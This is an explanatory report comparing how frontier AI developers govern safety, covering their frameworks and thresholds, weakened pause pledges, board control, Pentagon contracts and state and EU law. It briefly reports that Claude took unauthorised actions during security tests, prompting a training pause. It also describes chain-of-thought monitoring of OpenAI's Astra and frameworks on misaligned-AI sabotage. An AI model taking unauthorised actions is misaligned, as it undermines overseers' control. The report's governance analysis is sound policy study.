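# Comparing the safety governance and government ties of frontier AI developers

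## What is being compared, and which companies?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They differ in who advises them on safety, what rules they publish for handling severe risks, who controls their boards and what they supply to governments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. Where the law sets no common standard, outsiders judge a developer largely by comparing it with the others.

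One week in February 2026 shows how hard that is. On Thursday 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War) use the company's model, Claude, for anything the law permits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Late the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put his company's models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", but in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) OpenAI said it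 shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon's spokesman had meanwhile said that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

All the parties said roughly the same thing about what should not happen, but Anthropic's negotiation collapsed while OpenAI's ended in a deal. Comparing the two companies only by their stated red lines, or only by whether they signed, would miss what the dispute was about. Anthropic wanted the limits to hold as its own conditions, whatever the law allowed, while OpenAI relied on the contract's references to existing law, together with filters and staff under its own control.

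### The companies

The five developers with the fullest public record are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They are different kinds of organisation, which affects what anyone can find out about them.

Anthropic is a listed company. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), and the sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* overstates the legal duty when it says the company "prioritises"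 this purpose, because directors must consider it but don't have to put it first.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The business itself, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. A special "Class N" share would let the Foundation keep controlling the board even if it sold its 26% stake, according to Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that he expected the company to be ready to do so in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

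Google DeepMind, the maker of the Gemini models, is a unit of Google, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet. Investors cannot buy shares in Google DeepMind alone, and Alphabet's board is the one that matters for questions of control. Meta is a conglomerate that builds AI models and also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, has changed hands and names. It bought the social network X in March 2025. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced that it was acquiring xAI, as Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported. The unit took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI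 following Trump directive*, reported. Much of the material worth comparing still carries the older name, including the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard in which a panel of seven experts grades AI companies.

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. By December, all of the five developers except OpenAI were listed companies or parts of one. Listed companies must publish accounts and disclose a good deal about their directors and large shareholders, but these disclosures cover the company as a whole. Anthropic's filings concern an AI developer, whereas Alphabet's, Meta's and SpaceX's also have to cover search advertising, social networks or rockets, and may include very little about how the company decides whether a model is safe to release.

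The other four of the nine companies in the index are Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China. There is less evidence about these four. None of them had published a full safety framework as of 3 June 2026, when the index stopped collecting material.

### What the comparison covers

"Safety governance" is a loose phrase, and people use it for several things that call for different evidence. The table separates four of them.

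| Object | Question | Document that would settle it | Can outsiders read it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety advisers | Whom does the company consult before it releases a model, and can they stop it? | The advisory group's charter, and the record of an actual release decision | Charters sometimes, decision records rarely |
| Safety framework | What dangers will the company test for, and what will it do if it finds them? | The framework, and the test results for each model | Usually, for the five developers above |
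| Board | Who appoints and removes the directors? | The certificate of incorporation, the bylaws and any shareholder agreements | Mostly, for listed companies |
| Government contracts | What has the company agreed to supply, and on what conditions? | The signed agreement with its amendments | Seldom in full |

Safety advisers are people or committees, inside or outside the company, who review a model's risks and recommend what to do. Some are staff who see every test result, and others are eminent outsiders who meet a few times a year. Because the word "adviser" covers both, being listed as one on a company's website is weak evidence of influence.

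A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. It is usually built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability (such as giving a novice real help in building a biological weapon) at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Frameworks are the easiest documents to compare because they are public and follow a similar pattern, so they probably get more weight in comparisons than they deserve. The index's assessors noted that even the fuller recent frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

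The board of directors matters because it can normally dismiss the chief executive, and so can in principle overrule everyone else. A comparison therefore needs to establish who chooses the directors. Having independent-minded directors means more when nobody with a financial interest can replace them than when one shareholder can.

Contracts are the hardest to examine. OpenAI published several clauses of its agreement with the Pentagon, but not the whole text. Amodei said Anthropic's contracts had never included the two disputed uses, but he quoted no clauses. Readers can therefore only compare excerpts of OpenAI's terms with a summary of Anthropic's. OpenAI said its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's, and elsewhere in the same document it prefaced a similar claim with "based on what we know". It is unclear whether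 OpenAI had seen Anthropic's contract.

The four objects also depend on each other. A framework may promise that the company will hold back a dangerous model, but keeping that promise depends on whoever has the authority to withhold the model, and that person answers to the board. A contract can add pressure to release the model because a customer is waiting for it.

### Advice, promises and the two roles of government

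A safety panel or officer at an AI company may only advise on a model's release, or may hold a decision right, which is the power to approve or block it. Organisation charts tend to blur this difference, which matters when the advisers say no and the chief executive wants to go ahead. A distinguished panel without a veto may then have less influence than a little-known officer who must sign off on the release. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, so at present the group advises and the leadership decides. At Google DeepMind, the assessors could not establish which internal body, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives.

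Companies' conduct can also differ from their published commitments. The index rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but reports that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so someone who read only the policy would rank Meta too high. The index also found that the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed enough from their companies' commercial and political behaviour that it calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

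The Pentagon deal raises the same problem, but here it is harder to resolve. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the US government has for decades stretched what is technically legal to cover sweeping surveillance, so a limit that follows the law may exclude little. On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced additional contract language that rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. Amodei had named the purchase of such data as a gap in the law the week before. OpenAI presented the new wording as a clarification of principles it already held. It may have been, but the episode suggests that a red line in a public statement and the contract clause meant to enforce it need to be checked separately.

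Conduct is not always the better evidence, though. Outsiders can see almost nothing of what happens on a classified network. OpenAI says that running its models in the cloud, with its own filters, will let it verify that nobody crosses the red lines, but outsiders cannot check this. The information that does get out may be incomplete. The index's panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. A reported link deserves attention, but it is weaker evidence than a contract or an official finding.

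Finally, governments deal with developers both as customers, who negotiate price and terms, and as overseers, who make rules, inspect and can punish. In February 2026 the Pentagon acted in both roles. It asked for different contract terms, as a buyer may, and Amodei accepted that choosing its contractors was the department's prerogative. According to his statement, it also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers security, and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. An ordinary customer who dislikes the terms can take its business elsewhere, but it has neither of these powers.

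Other cases are easier to classify. California acted as an overseer when it intervened in OpenAI's move away from nonprofit status, and Bracy has urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share markets, to intervene as well. For SpaceX, the government is mainly a customer. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a multibillion-dollar business that grew on government contracts, so xAI now has a parent company with a lot of government business to lose, regardless of what xAI itself sells to the government. In China, government oversight partly takes the place of a company's own safety framework. According to the index, the ratings of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect the country's regulatory environment rather than independent leadership on safety. Counting all of these as "government ties" would obscure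 the difference between a sales contract and an investigation.

### Who uses such comparisons

Legislators want to know which voluntary practices they could reasonably make compulsory. If several competing companies already publish their test results, a law requiring publication is easier to defend. Bengio and colleagues wrote for legislators, who they say face an "evidence dilemma" because rules that come too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed.

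Investors care more about control. Someone who buys Anthropic shares needs to know how far the directors may favour the public purpose over profit, and a future buyer of OpenAI shares will want to understand the Class N share. Some investors acquired a stake in an AI developer without choosing to. Tesla put $2 billion into xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX, which left Tesla's shareholders with an indirect stake in a SpaceX subsidiary (Fortune, 2026).

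Staff use comparisons to put pressure on their own employers, since a rival's refusal gives them a precedent to cite. Fortune (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that on the day of Amodei's statement more than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for similar limits on military use of Gemini.

Buyers want to know in advance which uses a supplier will refuse. According to Amodei, the Pentagon said it would contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use", which prevents suppliers from setting limits beyond the law. A hospital or a bank would presumably ask about other things, such as reliability or what happens to its data, and might rank the same companies differently.

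Scorecards suit journalists, who need a result they can report briefly. The Future of Life Institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that covered the December 2025 edition of its scorecard. Developers also make comparisons, and theirs call for the most caution. When OpenAI compared its Pentagon contract with Anthropic's, it was defending a deal it had just signed, and Anthropic was a competitor whose place on classified networks was in doubt.

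## What do the published safety frameworks commit companies to?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The pledge was voluntary, but it made no exception for what competitors might do. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The frameworks have since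 become longer and more detailed, but the promise to stop has weakened.

### From a test result to a required action

Most frameworks follow the same sequence. The company chooses which severe risks to track and sets a capability threshold for each. It then tests its models by giving them dangerous tasks under controlled conditions. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on what users can ask or tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it). Someone, usually a senior executive, then decides whether to go ahead.

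OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in August 2026 shows how a safety framework works in practice. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

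On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Earlier models had reached only High. OpenAI began isolating its test environments, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the protection of its weights. It set up monitors to read the model's chain of thought (the working text it produces before it acts or answers) and alert security staff to risky behaviour. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

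OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's pause was narrower and covered only the work that fell short of its new controls. The pause may have complied with the rule, since OpenAI had not established that Astra was Critical and was specifying new controls as it went. OpenAI may also have read the rule generously, and the framework leaves that judgement to the company.

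On 18 August OpenAI set out further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, including more secure research environments and wider monitoring. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead and that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that, by 1 September, a broad release of Astra was coming soon, with its strongest cyber tools reserved for a limited group of testers.

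The threshold led to a public warning within a day and to expensive precautions. But OpenAI already had a possible Critical model while it was working out what such a model requires, and it was revising the rules while applying them. News of a broad release came less than four weeks after the warning, and no outsider had the power to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

### What the current frameworks cover

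The table gives the main versions and the severe risks that each one addresses.

| Developer | Framework | Severe risks covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025, under revision in August 2026) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
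| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, misalignment |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026), successor to a framework of February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025, since updated) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

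All five developers' frameworks cover biological weapons and some form of losing control of AI, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks. This is surprising because Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its index. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos anyway, though its policy would not have required such precautions.

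The Seoul commitments state that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. Most frameworks do poorly by that standard. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable, and that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. For example, a model meets Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Careful assessors could disagree about what counts as "significantly". Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which tests will determine whether a model meets the threshold.

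Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to being numerical. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also meets it if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice the pace would produce about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in the same year.

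Even this threshold proved hard to apply. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

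Then, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this, with good reason, because benchmark results come after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

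Numerical thresholds are not enough by themselves. xAI's August 2025 framework set a clear threshold, that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 queries on restricted subjects. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding". A vaguer threshold may well be worth more if crossing it has a definite consequence.

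**Security.** Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove every safeguard, so more dangerous models need better protection. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on what it calls ASL-3 protections, a set of filters, access controls and security measures that it already uses. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the security measures must withstand. For its more serious thresholds, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security that can stop most operations by capable state hackers, or about "SL4" on a scale by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It presents this as a recommendation, but promises to complete ambitious research projects on security itself.

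Google DeepMind also recommends security levels based on RAND's scale. According to Williams and colleagues, the company may adjust these levels if a model's abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. In its 2025 framework, xAI aimed lower, at stopping theft by a motivated non-state attacker.

**Internal use.** Companies use new models internally before releasing them, increasingly to build the next ones, so a framework that applies only at release will miss some of the risk. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. If it identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may be in use throughout that time.

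OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework added the risks of using misaligned models internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published on an AI safety forum, welcomed this but objected that the sections on safeguards don't set a required level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards. It credits Google DeepMind with adding internal use to its framework, and criticises xAI for having no test data on AI research abilities, which matter most when a developer uses its own models internally.

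### How the promise to pause changed

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach their red lines. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The change is visible in successive documents from three of the companies.

| Developer | Earlier position | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- |
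| Anthropic | 2023: the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind | July 2026: Anthropic will delay development in two situations defined by what competitors do, and "would strongly consider pausing" in others |
| OpenAI | December 2023: only models that score "high" or below after safeguards may undergo further development | April 2025: development of a Critical model halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival lacks comparable ones |
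| Google DeepMind | May 2024: if safeguards are not ready in time, the company puts development or deployment on hold, or adds other protocols | February 2025: adopting the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |

Google DeepMind removed the quoted sentence in September 2025 but kept the narrower provision on security levels.

The earlier commitments were less absolute than people sometimes remember. Google DeepMind's included an alternative to pausing. By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed for a period in which the company needed stronger safeguards but could not implement them immediately, and required it to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. Even so, Anthropic describes its policy of that period as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".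 Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that version 3.0 had removed explicit references to pausing. In April Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. This created no obligation, since any company is free to pause its own work.

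Companies have still paused some work despite the weaker wording. In August 2026, when OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, Anthropic held that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within weeks, Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during security tests. By then both companies were slowing some work, "but neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

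On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

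These steps go beyond anything version 3.4 clearly required. Meeting the automated-research threshold on 10 November triggered a list of planned measures but did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The measures included logging all critical AI development, having AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and internal testing that finds more ways around the company's safeguards than its paid outside testers do. Anthropic had already met the testing goal for its biological-weapons filters in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

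A defender of the new policy can fairly say that Anthropic paused although no rule required it, and that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial loss in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders currently want, but weaker evidence of what they would do if a rival were well ahead, which is when a binding promise would matter most.

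### Clauses that depend on competitors

Companies usually make a promise conditional because of marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what is already there. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already available, a company may make the world little safer by holding its own back. Williams and colleagues found at least six companies whose frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly: the three in the table, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's framework of February 2025 counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so an equally dangerous rival model could in principle keep Meta's below the threshold.

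OpenAI's clause lets it relax its own requirements only if another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic had a similar clause until 2026. The current one instead defines when Anthropic must delay development. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their safety. It also promises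 a significant effort to copy any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but not necessarily to delay development to do so.

Anthropic must delay if it is well ahead, or if everyone near it is careful. The commitments don't cover the case in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic is unlikely to be well ahead soon, given how close Amodei says the US companies are. The second condition requires strong evidence about competitors' safety, which is rarely public. After the November finding, the two conditions were probably closer to mattering than ever before, but it would still have been hard to show that either applied. Anthropic does face an extra step in the uncovered case. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must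 approve the risk report. The trust has no financial stake in the company and elects most of its directors.

Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite as a response to what it had learned in more than two years with the policy. The main reason it gives in the policy is a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In June 2026 it added that a slowdown would be credible only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could verify each other's compliance, according to Quartz (2026). It argued that the temptation to cheat would be enormous because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. OpenAI gives a narrower reason, which is that protecting its own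 model can reduce the risk only so far when another developer's model is unprotected. Companies presumably also want to avoid paying for safeguards that their rivals skip, though Williams and colleagues did not find this stated openly in any framework.

The objection to clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker is that they encourage a race to the bottom. Williams and colleagues compare using one to an aircraft manufacturer asking its regulator for looser safety rules because a competitor's aircraft had killed more people. To use such a clause honestly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would add no meaningful risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably, because developers struggle to measure their own models, let alone others',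 and a rival may keep some safeguards secret. Some risks also grow with the number of people who use a weakly protected model, whoever made it, and two models with different strengths can be more dangerous together than either alone. Standards could then collapse suddenly, if one careless release gives every other company an excuse to relax its safeguards, or erode through many small increases in risk that each look acceptable.

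OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer helps less than it seems to. It stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but OpenAI's minimum protections still depend on those of whichever capable developer is. This is close to the outcome Anthropic warns about, in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

Whether the clauses do more harm than good depends mostly on how much one company's restraint influences the others. If it has no influence, a company that pauses alone mainly loses its position. But Amodei has long argued that the influence is large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices at one company attract recruits and customers until competitors copy them, and he calls these effects very strong. If he is right, unilateral commitments are more valuable than Anthropic assumes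 in its policy. He also says that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and that an outright halt would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. These are reasons to limit how long a company pauses alone, but they do not show that it should make no unconditional promises.

### What the law now requires

Several laws have turned parts of this voluntary system into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material changes. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal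 use of their models. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits, unlike the other two state laws.

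SB 53 requires a company to keep its commitments but lets the company decide most of what they are. A developer with vague thresholds can comply by applying them vaguely. The legal duty also may not apply to a company's best-known document. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how its practices fit California's law and the European code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal practices, some of which go further than the law. To find out which commitments a court could enforce, a reader would have to start with the compliance documents.

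European law requires more. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since 2 August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office, define which levels of risk they accept, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. This restores something like the old promise to pause, although the developer still proposes the criteria. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act's duties apply to both. It is unclear whether a company may justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a competitor's.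 Williams and colleagues found that the code appeared to allow this for security when the comparison is with openly available models, but was ambiguous on other safeguards.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and Congress has debated overriding state laws. According to Lotz, Amodei wants any federal bill to set mainly a minimum standard that states may exceed.

### Developers without a published framework

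Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were the four developers with no published framework in mid-2026. Mistral and Z.ai had broken a promise, since both had signed the Seoul commitments (Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu). Mistral has also signed the EU code, which requires a framework but does not always require the company to publish it in full, so Mistral may have given regulators a document that outsiders cannot see.

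Under rules in force since August 2023, Chinese developers must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer the public a chatbot or other service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document from China's standards committee lists 31 risks to test for and sets pass marks. For example, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list that it should not answer. These pass marks are more measurable than almost anything in the American frameworks, and the state can keep a service off the market.

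China's binding rules mostly concern dangers other than catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The 31 risks that models are tested for include political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights, and the 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally. A model could pass all these tests and still be able to help an expert design a new pathogen. Chinese authorities have also published guidance on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but it is not binding. The Future of Life Institute therefore describes relying entirely on government guidance for highly advanced AI as "complete passivity". Chinese developers could do more under the present rules, as Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, is among the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025.

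## Who advises on safety, and who can stop a release?

A threshold in a safety framework takes effect only when someone decides that a model has crossed it and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Senior executives make that judgement at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google DeepMind assigns it to an unnamed "governance function", and the Future of Life Institute could not find anyone at xAI responsible for it. The table shows the steps from test results to launch, based on the frameworks that the institute reviewed in mid-2026 and Anthropic's July policy.

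| Developer | Who prepares the evidence | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | In-house experts, who draft a risk report | Staff and usually outside experts, who criticise the draft | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports, but usually learn of the decision afterwards |
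| OpenAI | Staff who write reports on capabilities and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group | "OpenAI Leadership" | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who carry out safety, legal and compliance reviews | Internal councils, named only in an older framework | An unnamed "governance function" | Not stated |
| Meta | Staff under the Director of Alignment and Risk | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | The Chief AI Officer | The board oversees compliance, but its power over releases is not stated |
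| xAI | Not stated | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

### Inside the companies

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The officer, a staff member, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, decides how to interpret it and receives reports of breaches. After Anthropic's experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for its weaknesses, the officer and the chief executive receive the draft and the criticism and make the final decision together.

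This is the closest thing to an internal veto at any of the five companies, but Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. An officer who works for the chief executive may find it hard to keep opposing him. The full procedure also applies only to the periodic risk reports. For a launch between reports, Anthropic may have to publish an analysis of the new model, but the policy doesn't require internal criticism first.

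Under the 2025 policy, the company sent decisions to the board and the trust before moving forward, according to an earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer decide first, then "promptly" share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with both bodies. However, both bodies must approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

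At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It then assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. For example, the group concluded that the "thinking" version of GPT-5 had reached the High threshold. The preparedness team compiled a report on the safeguards, and outside testers tried to break them before the release.

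OpenAI describes the group as a cross-functional body of company leaders, so its members advise their own colleagues. Leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and leadership's decision stands unless the Safety and Security Committee reverses it.

OpenAI's leaders can override the group to be either more or less cautious than it recommends. Only the power to be less cautious is worrying, and OpenAI could remove it while keeping the other. There is still a reasonable case for letting executives decide, because they are accountable for the whole company, and a group with a veto but no responsibility for the consequences might block too much.

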